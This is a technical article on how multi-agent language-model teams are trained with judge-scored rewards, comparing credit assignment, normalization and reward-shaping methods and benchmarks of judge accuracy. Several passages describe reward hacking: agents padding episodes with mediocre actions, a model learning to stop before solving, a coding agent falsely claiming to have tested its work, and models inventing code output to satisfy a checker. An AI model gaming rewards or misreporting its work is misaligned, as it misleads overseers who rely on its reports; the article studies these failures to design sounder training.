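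Replay also has to restore everything that could affect the rest of the run, which in the data-science pipeline includes files as well as text. If a copy of `X_test.pkl` from another attempt were still in the folder, the Analyst would succeed and the Data Engineer's mistake would seem harmless.

A test that takes less computation is to remove an agent and see how the outcome changes. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for two-agent teams. In the example, the task fails whether the Data Engineer is forgetful or absent, so the forgetful Data Engineer's contribution under this test is 0 instead of −0.67. Chen and colleagues show that removal shifts the credit of all of an agent's alternatives by the same amount, so the ranking of those alternatives stays correct, but comparisons between agents may be wrong.

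### One critic for the whole team

Another option is to have one language model score all the agents together. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LLM-MCA. The critic, the seven-billion-parameter model Gemma-7B, receives the rules of a game, what every agent saw and did, and the reward the team earned. It returns a number for each agent at each moment, with an explanation. It can also read a batch of finished attempts at once. In the missing-file example, such a critic's input would include the crash when it scored the Data Engineer.

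The agents in these experiments were small neural networks playing grid games, not language models. In a game where robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, teams trained with LLM-MCA scored 13.3 on average, against 1.8 for the best of three conventional methods. In a game about collecting apples, the gap was smaller, 0.93 against 0.85. But the critic was also given the goal of each game and rewarded agents for reaching subgoals it chose itself, while the conventional methods learned only from the team's reward, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from dividing credit well.

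*LangMARL* (2026) uses a central critic that reads a complete trajectory and writes an assessment of each language-model agent's contribution. A separate component uses these assessments to revise the agents' policies in natural language. A view of the whole team matters more when its structure can change. In some systems an orchestrator decides which other agents to create, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that this decision also needs to be assigned credit or blame. MAPPA avoids the issue by fixing the agents and their order.

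### Credit rules written as code

A language model can also write a program that divides the credit. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' *QLLM* (2025), each agent has a small network that estimates the value of its own action. The program combines these estimates into a value for the team:

Q_team = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ + b

The weights w and the constant b depend on the state of the game. Training compares the team's value with the rewards the team earns, then adjusts each agent's network according to that agent's weight. An agent whose weight is near 0 in a given state learns almost nothing from that state.

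The language model DeepSeek-R1 writes several candidate programs and corrects any that fail to run. A language model acting as evaluator then picks one by reading the code and the task description, without any data on how well the candidates work. The chosen program stays fixed, so training needs no further calls to a language model.

One program, for a football game, gives extra weight to a player who has the ball near the opponents' goal. At a distance of 0.3 on the game's scale, that player gets more than 99% of the weight, so a teammate who drew a defender away at that moment would get almost none. The rule is plausible, but nobody checked it against the real effect of each player's actions. QLLM nevertheless did better than conventional methods in several games, perhaps because its agents still learn from the team's real reward.

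MAPPA's rules about missing files are also simple enough to write as code. A program could check for `X_test.pkl` and lower the Data Engineer's score if it is missing, using almost no compute and with no risk of misreading the file list. The judge would then be needed only for questions that a program can't answer, such as whether the preprocessing suits the data.

### Tracing credit back from the outcome

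Li and colleagues propose a way to give MAPPA's judge information about the outcome, but they haven't tested it. The judge would first score each action as it does now, which gives a process score p. Once the result is known, it would start with the last agent and ask how much of the result that agent's work explains. It would pass the unexplained part back to the agent before, and so on to the start. Each action's share of the outcome is Δ, and its final reward is

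f = αp + βΔ

where α and β set how much each part counts. The shares should add up to roughly the value of the outcome. In practice the judge would describe the unexplained part in words, not subtract one number from another.

In the missing-file example, suppose that failure counts as −1, α and β are both 0.5, and p comes from the project page's scores. The judge might put most of the blame on the Data Engineer and a little on the Analyst for not checking the file list:

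| Agent | Process score p | Share of the outcome Δ | Final reward f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.30 |
| Modeler | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Analyst | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 |

The gap between the Data Engineer and the Analyst grows from 0.3 to 0.55, and the Modeler still gets credit for good work. The method would help more with mistakes that aren't on any checklist, since the judge could look for their causes after seeing a poor result. It requires a second round of judge calls, which have to run one after another because each depends on the one before. It also needs some measure of the outcome, so it would be less suited than MAPPA to tasks without an answer key.

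Li and colleagues expect the outcome shares to make reward hacking harder. That depends on the judge dividing the outcome correctly, and the procedure could lead to certain errors. Because the judge starts at the end and stops when it finds a reasonable explanation, it may blame the Analyst for trying to load a missing file before checking which agent failed to save it. And because the shares have to add up to the outcome, at least one agent gets blamed even when the task was impossible.

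These shares would still be untested explanations. In PROVER, a method from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge picks out a suspicious part of the run, and fresh continuations determine how much credit or blame that part gets. In the example, replaying only the Data Engineer's final turn, with four alternatives and four continuations each, would take 16 partial runs instead of 160. The judge could still pick the wrong turn, but the replays would then show little or no effect.

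## How scores become changes to the agents' weights

MAPPA uses an algorithm called REINFORCE++ to turn the judge's scores for actions into changes in the agents' weights. This conversion creates its own incentives. Under MAPPA's rules, an agent can earn more for three mediocre actions than for one excellent action.

### From a score to an update

Each training step on data science starts with 16 tasks. The team attempts each task twice, which gives 32 attempts and up to 320 actions to score. The program stores each action with its input and score, then sends it to the agent that took it. The agents have separate weights, so each learns only from its own actions. Because agents take different numbers of turns, the machines that run attempts in parallel end up with different numbers of actions. Before training, the program discards scored actions from the machines with more, so that every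 machine has the same number as the one with the fewest.

The algorithm first subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the agent's probabilities differ from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The program estimates it by comparing the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give each token the agent wrote. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds up these differences over the rest of the text. Li and colleagues set β, which multiplies the KL term, to 0.01. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens and gives each one 1% more probability than the starting model would. The logarithm of 1.01 is about 0.01, so the differences add up to about 10 and the penalty is about 0.1. Because the score runs from 0 to 1, that equals one point on the judge's ten-point scale. The penalty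 discourages strange text that happens to score well, but it also applies to changes that improve the work.

Next, the algorithm computes the return-to-go (G), which is the action's own reward plus the rewards of all the agent's later actions in the same attempt:

G₁ = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The sum credits an early action for the later work it makes possible. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Li and colleagues don't, because they consider every action in a short workflow to contribute equally to the result. According to the paper's appendix, each agent's sum covers only that agent's own actions, so in the missing-file example the Data Engineer's return doesn't include the score for the Analyst's crash.

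The algorithm then compares the returns of all actions by all agents in the batch:

A = (G − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average return and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns spread. The result, A, is the advantage. This is batch normalization, and it makes the average advantage 0 however high or low the judge tends to score.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights with a clipped update, a rule from an older algorithm called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). If a token has a positive advantage, the algorithm stops raising its probability once it reaches 1.2 times what it was when the agent wrote the token. If the advantage is negative, the algorithm stops lowering the probability at 0.8 times. For a token that started at 0.30, these limits are 0.36 and 0.24. They matter only if the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch, because no probability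 has changed before the first update. Li and colleagues consider clipping especially useful for teams, since one unstable agent can disrupt all the agents after it.

### Why MAPPA does not compare attempts at the same task

The best-known alternative is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It has the model answer the same question many times, 64 in the original experiments, and compares each answer's reward only with the others in that group, so answers to hard questions aren't compared with answers to easy ones. The formula is the same as in batch normalization, but it uses the group's average and standard deviation. The group average also replaces the value function that PPO has to train, which is usually about as large as the agent.

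Li and colleagues reject GRPO because it assumes that every attempt in a group starts from the same input. In a team, only the first agent's first action meets that condition. In two attempts at the same mathematics problem, the Problem Solver writes different drafts, so the Code Executor has different text to check. A low score may then reflect a bad draft. Training one agent at a time, with the earlier agents' output held fixed, would give every attempt the same input. But each agent would need its own set of runs, and the agents couldn't adapt to one another.

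This objection is weaker than it looks, because MAPPA's batch normalization compares actions that have even less in common. A Code Executor checking one draft of a geometry problem is in a similar position to one checking another draft of it, but in a very different position from a Verifier answering a probability question. Differences between inputs make a comparison noisier, and batch normalization adds more of them.

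A better argument against GRPO is that MAPPA makes only two attempts per task. With two rewards, the average is halfway between them and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would produce the same update as scores of 0.61 and 0.60, even though the second gap may be only noise in the judge's scoring.

Hu and colleagues make a similar point about larger groups. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, a trivial difference between them gets a full-sized update. They write that the advantage can "explode" in this case, although in a group of eight it can't exceed about 2.65. A large batch has a more stable standard deviation, so small differences produce small updates.

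The REINFORCE++ experiments favor batch normalization, though none of the agent or reasoning tests used a judge's step scores. In one experiment, a model was trained on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but solved none of the next year's on the first try, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 tries per problem, REINFORCE++ solved 40% of the new problems and GRPO 0.4%. In a more realistic test, where a model used Python to solve mathematics problems, a variant of REINFORCE++ averaged 24.1%, slightly above GRPO's 22.6%. This variant first subtracts the average reward for the same problem, which is the most useful part of GRPO.

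### A preference for one kind of task

Comparing all the scores in a batch causes problems when the judge scores some tasks more generously than others. The numbers below are an illustration, not data from MAPPA. An agent makes two attempts at a regression task and two at a classification task, taking one action in each. The judge adds 0.2 to every regression score.

| Action | Score | Advantage within the batch | Advantage within the task |
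|---|---|---|---|
| Better regression attempt | 0.8 | +1.4 | +1 |
| Worse regression attempt | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Better classification attempt | 0.6 | 0 | +1 |
| Worse classification attempt | 0.4 | −1.4 | −1 |

The batch average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Batch normalization neither reinforces the better classification attempt nor discourages the worse regression attempt. Comparing attempts within each task removes the effect of the judge's preference and recovers the right order.

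The distortion would average out over enough attempts at each task. Suppose every action on a task gets the same bonus b. Its average effect on the weights is

Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) × b = b × ∇Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

where π(a) is the probability of action a, Σ adds up over all possible actions, and ∇ is the rate of change as the weights change. A bonus pushes up the probability of every action the agent tries, but probabilities have to add up to 1, so the pushes cancel.

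With two attempts per task, the effects of the judge's preference for regression tasks don't cancel within a batch. Training reinforces whatever the agent happened to do on regression tasks and discourages whatever it did on classification tasks, even though the alternatives may be worse. But agents can't choose their tasks, so they can't raise their scores by doing more regression. Li and colleagues suspect the judge's preference caused the drift toward regression tasks that they saw in training. It could have this effect, but wouldn't necessarily.

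*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in training one agent on many tasks, and reports that normalizing each task separately let the agent learn from less data. *AgentRL* (2025), a framework for training language-model agents in several environments at once, also gives each task's advantages an average of 0 and the same spread. Separate normalization also keeps updates equal across tasks when a judge's scores vary more on one kind of task, whereas normalizing across the whole batch gives that task larger updates.

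MAPPA could do this without returning to groups of two, for example by comparing all regression attempts. It could also use Hu and colleagues' variant, which subtracts the task's average and then divides by the whole batch's standard deviation. In the illustration, this gives the same +1 and −1 as comparison within each task. Unlike GRPO, it also keeps a gap of 0.01 small when most gaps in the batch are large. Hu and colleagues recommend the variant for agents that use tools over several turns, but the plain version for training with process reward models. MAPPA combines tool use with step scores, so their advice supports either version.

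### Comparing different agents with each other

The same problem arises between agents. Suppose each agent used all its turns and every turn got that agent's average score from before training: 5.4 for the Data Engineer (three turns), 4.6 for the Modeler (five) and 5.6 for the Analyst (two). Adding up later scores would give the Data Engineer's actions an average return of about 1.1, the Modeler's 1.4 and the Analyst's 0.8. Despite having the highest scores, the Analyst would have the lowest returns, and both its actions would fall below the batch average and get negative advantages only because it has fewer turns.

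Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out how such gaps affect training. They studied teams trained with GRPO, where all agents share one outcome reward and one baseline. Agents' average rewards can differ even then. If a team calls its search agent more often on hard questions, for example, more of that agent's actions come from failed attempts. The typical squared size of an agent's updates grows roughly in proportion to

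(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of that agent's rewards, and μ and σ are those of the whole group. If an agent's average is two standard deviations from the group's, the factor is at least 4. The extra size is mostly noise, for the same reason that a fixed bonus cancels out on average, but large noisy updates can still wreck training. Giving each agent its own average and standard deviation brings the factor back to 1.

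Feng and colleagues tested separate baselines on teams whose agents had separate weights, as MAPPA's do. A two-agent mathematics team built on Qwen3-4B improved from 57.5% to 61.1% on average. A three-agent search team built on a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 28.0% to 43.8%, but mainly because training with the shared baseline had failed, leaving a team that never called its search agent. In the other three search set-ups, the gains were between 1 and 2.5 points. Separate baselines seem to bring a modest improvement in most cases and occasionally prevent training from failing. MAPPA's agents differ in their scores as well as their number of turns, so they may need separate baselines more than Feng and colleagues' agents did.

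### Why adding up scores rewards extra actions

MAPPA's scores are never negative, so apart from the drift penalty, an extra action can only raise the return of the actions before it. Suppose the Data Engineer prepares the same tables in two attempts. In the first, it takes three actions, and the judge scores each at 0.5. In the second, it takes one action, which the judge scores at 0.9. The opening action has a return of 1.5 in the first attempt and 0.9 in the second. If these four actions were the whole batch, their advantages would be as follows:

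| Action | Score | Return-to-go | Sum, then normalize (MAPPA) | Normalize, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attempt, first action | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.47 | −1.73 |
| Long attempt, second action | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.07 | −1.15 |
| Long attempt, third action | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.33 | −0.58 |
| Short attempt, only action | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.21 | +1.73 |

Under MAPPA's method, training would make the best action in the batch slightly less likely and the opening of the long attempt much more likely. A preference for one kind of task would average out, but this effect doesn't, because the agent can choose whether to finish in one action or three. The turn limits restrict the effect, but a Modeler could still collect a total of 2.5 from five mediocre actions.

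The last column normalizes the scores before adding them up, as *DeepSeekMath* does in a version of GRPO that accepts step scores. An action therefore raises the total only if it scored above average. This corrects the ranking here but creates a different incentive for the agent, which is to stop early when its remaining actions are likely to score below average.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed how summing step scores can reward a model for stopping early. They trained a process reward model on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used its scores to train models on mathematics problems. The reward model gave positive scores to good steps and negative scores to mistakes. One training example had three steps of thinking about the problem, then six steps of solving it, some of them wrong. Each step's return was the sum of its own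 score and all later scores. The returns were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the thinking steps and between −0.17 and −1.24 for the solving steps. One correct solving step scored 0.90, but its return was negative because of the mistakes after it.

If the model had stopped after the three thinking steps, its total would have been 2.71, higher than the 2.54 it earned by attempting a solution. The model therefore learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5% before training. Adding a ground-truth reward on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

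Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to replace the sum with the minimum. An attempt is then worth only as much as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and every later step gets 0. They implement this by reweighting the scores before the usual sum:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The lowest score gets the largest weight, and as T approaches 0 it gets all the weight. In the example, with T set to 1, every step's return became negative, so thinking without solving was no longer rewarded, and the first wrong step got the largest penalty. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best version of the model averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on ground truth alone. But the minimum only delayed reward hacking, which appeared at around step 270. Adding ground truth for a tenth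 of the problems raised the average to 53.3%.

Their result doesn't transfer directly to MAPPA, because the two scales have different zero points. A mistake lowered their sum, which rewarded stopping before the hard part, whereas even a bad action adds to MAPPA's sum, which rewards continuing. Using the minimum instead of the sum would remove the reward for continuing. Three actions scored 0.5 would then give the first a return of 0.5, below the 0.9 for the single excellent action.

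But the rule that later steps get 0 could give the better of two actions the lower return on MAPPA's scale, where 0 is the worst possible score. For example, if an agent's two actions scored 0.3 and 0.9, their returns would be 0.3 and 0. Subtracting 0.5 from every score first would fix this, giving returns of −0.2 and 0.

Using the minimum also makes a whole attempt depend on the judge's lowest score, even if that score was a mistake. And since each extra action can lower the minimum but never raise it, agents may avoid useful exploration, such as looking at the data before cleaning it. Another option is to train on each action using only its own score, but this may make the agent short-sighted.

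### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for intermediate steps caused problems long before language models. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It was rewarded for moving toward the goal but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles. The slides present Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which gives the condition under which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

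The condition uses a number for each state, where a state is the situation at one point in an attempt, such as the files saved so far. This number, Φ(s), is the state's potential. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, as in MAPPA, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards add up to

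[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the final state always has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends on where the attempt started and not on what the agent did. For any policy π, the expected total reward J is therefore

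J_with extra rewards(π) = J_original(π) − average Φ(s₀)

Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this form of the result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The terms cancel the same way with discounting.

Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary for extra rewards to be safe in every environment. Suppose there is no discounting and two routes lead from the same start to the same state, but an agent collects more extra reward on one of them. In an environment where the other route is slightly better, the extra reward can make the agent choose the worse route. Extra rewards are therefore safe in every environment only if they add up to the same total on all routes between any two states, and to 0 on any loop back to the same state. Defining Φ(s) as the total on any route from the start to s then makes every extra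 reward a change in potential.

Raw judge scores fail this test. The judge can score the tidier of two scripts higher even when both save identical files, and an action that changes nothing can still earn 0.5. Suppose a team gets 1 point for success, plus the judge's scores. A single action scored 0.9 leads to success 60% of the time, while three actions scored 0.5 each lead to success 50% of the time. The single action is the better choice, but its expected total is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, against 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 for the three, so adding the judge's scores changes the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that when language models design step rewards, bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly may favor longer attempts or delay the end of the task.

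A judge could meet the condition by rating states instead of actions. It might estimate the team's chance of success at 0.2 with the raw tables, 0.5 with cleaned tables and 0.8 with a trained model. The final state counts as 0. The extra rewards would be the changes from each rating to the next, +0.3, +0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. Pointless actions would earn nothing, and an agent that broke a file would lose exactly what it gained by repairing it.

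The guarantee would hold even if the judge's estimates were wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that it holds for any potential, as long as final states have a potential of 0. Accuracy still affects how fast the agent learns. The return from any state becomes the outcome minus that state's potential, so the judge's estimate serves as a baseline. This baseline removes noise from the training signal if the estimate is good and adds noise if it is bad.

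MAPPA couldn't simply switch to this kind of reward, because it has no separate outcome reward for the guarantee to apply to. If changes in potential were the only reward, every policy would earn the same total and there would be nothing to learn. If the final state kept its potential, the total would depend on the judge's opinion of the final result, which is an outcome reward. This kind of reward therefore needs some other measure of success, which many tasks without an answer key lack.

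Several projects have used potentials where such a measure exists. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) turns a language model's feedback into a potential and argues that other systems should either do the same or explain why they don't. But the guarantee is hard to keep in practice. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, rewards changes in potential but then applies GRPO's normalization, and the paper acknowledges that the exact guarantee no longer holds.

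*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) departs further from the theorem. It adds each step's change in potential to that step's advantage, without summing the later changes. If the method overrates a search result, the step that found it keeps the extra credit, even if the estimate falls at the next step.

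## How often judges are right about a single step

MAPPA's agents learn from the judge's scores whether or not they are right, so the method depends on how often the judge scores a single action correctly. Researchers measure this by having people label the steps of finished trajectories and comparing a judge's labels with theirs. Until 2026, these tests mainly covered mathematics, where a step is usually either valid or not.

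### A test with 8,509 labeled steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test for agents that use tools. Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted 200 tasks, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Some tasks were questions that take several searches, and others were customer-service requests that the agent had to handle under a company's rules. Two experts independently gave each step one of three labels.

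| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | Calling the right tool, or fixing an earlier mistake |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little or no effect | Opening a valid web address that returns an error |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | Misreading a tool's output, or repeating a failed action unchanged |

The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. Fan and colleagues then gave the trajectories to 20 language models and asked each to label every step. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the experts' labels. GPT-5.2 with reasoning matched 71.0%, and the best open model, Qwen3-30B, matched 68.5%.

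The published shares of each label imply that about 63% of all steps were labeled +1, so a judge that approved every step would have matched about 63% of the labels. Eight of the eleven open models did worse than that. The experts who made the original labels had seen suggestions from three language models, so a separate group relabeled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and matched 84.1% of the original labels. Averaged over all steps, the best judge came close to this rate of human agreement.

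Finding the first error was harder. Gemini picked the same first error as the experts, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The labeling rules help explain the gap, because every later step that depends on a mistake also counts as −1 until the agent corrects it. A judge that flags the mistake two steps late can therefore still match most of the labels, but training on its scores would penalize the later steps and not the mistake itself. In the longest quarter of trajectories, the models' first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points and their step accuracy by 4 to 13.

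Under this rule, an agent that works sensibly from a bad file gets −1, whereas MAPPA's judge is supposed to not penalize agents for problems they inherit. So a judge's accuracy on this test only roughly indicates how well it would score a team.

### Too much credit for exploratory steps

Fan and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen3-30B both gave +1 too often, Qwen3-30B more so. Both did worst on neutral steps, which they often labeled +1.

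A neutral step is hard to recognize because its value often depends on what happens later. A search that finds nothing may rule out a possibility or waste time. The models had trouble telling acceptable exploration (which should score 0) from redundant attempts (−1) and from thorough searches that the task requires (+1).

Batch normalization would cancel a bias that raised every score equally, but this one mainly raises the scores of steps that deserve less, so it narrows the gap between the scores of useful and useless steps. In MAPPA, it would add to the incentive to take extra actions, because an agent could get good scores for steps that look sensible but achieve nothing.

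### Progress is harder to judge than completion

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on agents that operate a desktop computer. It divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family then answered the same questions, with the whole trajectory as input.

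The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Random guessing scores at most 50. The human column shows how well a second person, working independently, matched the labels. Both models used their maximum reasoning effort.

| Question about the step | GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | Human |
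|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 97.0 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 58.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 52.8 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 93.3 | 97.6 |
| Average | 82.0 | 75.7 | 95.4 |

Sol was close to human level on completion but about 19 points below it on progress. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress is more subjective. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably answer either way. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, because two people working separately still agreed closely.

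Step-by-step rewards need the progress label most. A trajectory can have hundreds of steps, and only about nine of them complete a subgoal. If the judge rewarded only completed subgoals, the agent would face the old credit-assignment problem on a smaller scale, with one reward for all the steps that led to each subgoal. To do better, the judge has to tell useful steps from wasted ones before the subgoal is complete. Luna cost about a sixteenth as much as Sol and nearly matched it at judging completion, but it did little better than guessing on progress. Rewarding only completed subgoals would give the agent fewer but much more reliable signals.

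The judges also tended to overestimate feasibility. People marked subgoals as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, compared with 9.7% for Sol without reasoning and 5.1% for Sol with maximum reasoning. More reasoning widened this gap, even though it improved most other scores.

### Judging a step before the outcome is known

In both of these tests, the judge saw the whole trajectory. MAPPA's judge does not see later events, and *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested judges under a similar restriction. The judges looked for errors in customer-service and data-science trajectories one step at a time, with only the earlier steps as context. Human annotators, who had the complete trajectory, then reviewed every error the judges flagged.

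The annotators fully agreed with 555 of the 1,131 flags. In another 289 cases, the judge flagged the right step but explained the error badly. The remaining 287, about a quarter, were false alarms. Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge got the location right in about 88% of cases and the reasoning right in about 65%.

| Judge | Flags | False alarms | Errors correctly located |
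|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 16% | 362 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 41% | 266 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 248 | 13% | 216 |

More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B much more accurate. Qwen3-235B had the lowest rate of false alarms but also found the fewest real errors. Nobody reviewed the steps the judges passed, so the total number of missed errors is unknown.

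In one data-science trajectory, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step as an error. MAPPA's judge could do the same to a Data Engineer that spends its first turn looking at the tables. But the experiment can't show how many false alarms the missing context caused, because no judge had the full trajectory. The prompt probably contributed, since its instructions were to report any error, including inefficient steps. This may be why these judges found fault too easily, while those in AgentProcessBench approved too easily. MAPPA's judge has an advantage over them because it receives the result of the tool call it is scoring.

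### Why finding errors is not enough

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed that a judge can find almost every error and still be useless. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script handled each request correctly, and a program then planted one fault in a copy of the run, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The judges assessed 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. The last column compares faulty runs with their clean versions.

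| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference between matched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, given only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 16 points |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 83 points |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −1 point |

The smallest model caught nearly every fault because it flagged nearly every run. It would be useless as a source of rewards, since good and bad attempts would get the same score. The last column is therefore a better measure of a judge's usefulness than the share of errors the judge finds.

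The result for the step-checking judge probably overstates its accuracy, because each run had a single planted fault and the correct procedure was always the same. Mohammadi also had a language model run the desk for 60 requests. A rule-based checker found errors in 13 of those runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only six of the 13.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Errors that a judge makes whenever an action has a certain feature add up in training, while random errors, which are equally likely whatever the action looks like, tend to cancel out.

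Suppose the judge gives each action a 1 or a 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) show that random errors shrink the average difference between good and bad actions:

observed difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

Here a is the share of bad actions that the judge approves, and b is the share of good actions that it rejects. The factor 1 − a − b is the judge's approval rate for good actions minus its approval rate for bad ones, which is essentially what Mohammadi measured. As long as this difference is positive, good actions score higher on average.

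For example, suppose a coding agent either tests its work or falsely claims to have tested it. The correct score is 1 for 60% of honest attempts and 0 for the rest, and it is always 0 for false claims. At the start of training, 5% of attempts contain a false claim. One judge gives the wrong score to a random 20% of attempts. The other scores every honest attempt correctly but gives every false claim a 1, so it is right 95% of the time.

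| Kind of attempt | Average score deserved | From the judge with random errors (80% right) | From the judge with consistent errors (95% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest testing | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| False claim | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The random errors shrink the gap from 0.60 to 0.36, but honest testing stays ahead. The gap is now harder to measure, so the algorithm would need nearly five times as many attempts of each kind to reach the same relative precision.

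Training on the more accurate judge's scores would produce the worse agent, because that judge scores false claims higher than honest work. Training therefore makes false claims more common. Once half of all attempts contain them, the judge's accuracy is only 50%, even though the average score has risen from 0.62 to 0.80. Using more attempts would only reinforce the false claims more reliably.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how a checker's errors affect training by adding errors to an otherwise perfect answer checker and using it to train two small models on decimal arithmetic. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the checker rejected everything written in English, one model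 learned to answer in Chinese.

Consistently approving wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they began writing code with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The results differed because the made-up code replaced the arithmetic, whereas a model can write "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic.

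The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, whether too high or too low. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at first but produced worse models, probably because it taught them to give answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

These checkers assessed final answers to arithmetic problems, so the results apply only indirectly to judges that score an agent's steps. Random errors aren't always harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Random errors can also lower the final result when the amount of training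 is fixed or the algorithm penalizes drift from the starting model, as MAPPA's does.

Asking the judge several times reduces random errors but not consistent ones. In 50 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise to its reply. A majority vote over three answers from the step-checking judge missed the fault in 42 of these runs, and in 32 of those 42, none of the three answers flagged a fault. Using different models helps less than one might expect. According to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

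### Does a more accurate judge train a better agent?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared several ways of prompting a judge to grade answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. They measured accuracy by comparing each judge's verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. To measure how well the judges trained other models, they used the grades to train two models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, then had a stronger model grade the results.

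In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion as true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false marks in all four settings, but training on the ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker judge, it did so in only three of eight.

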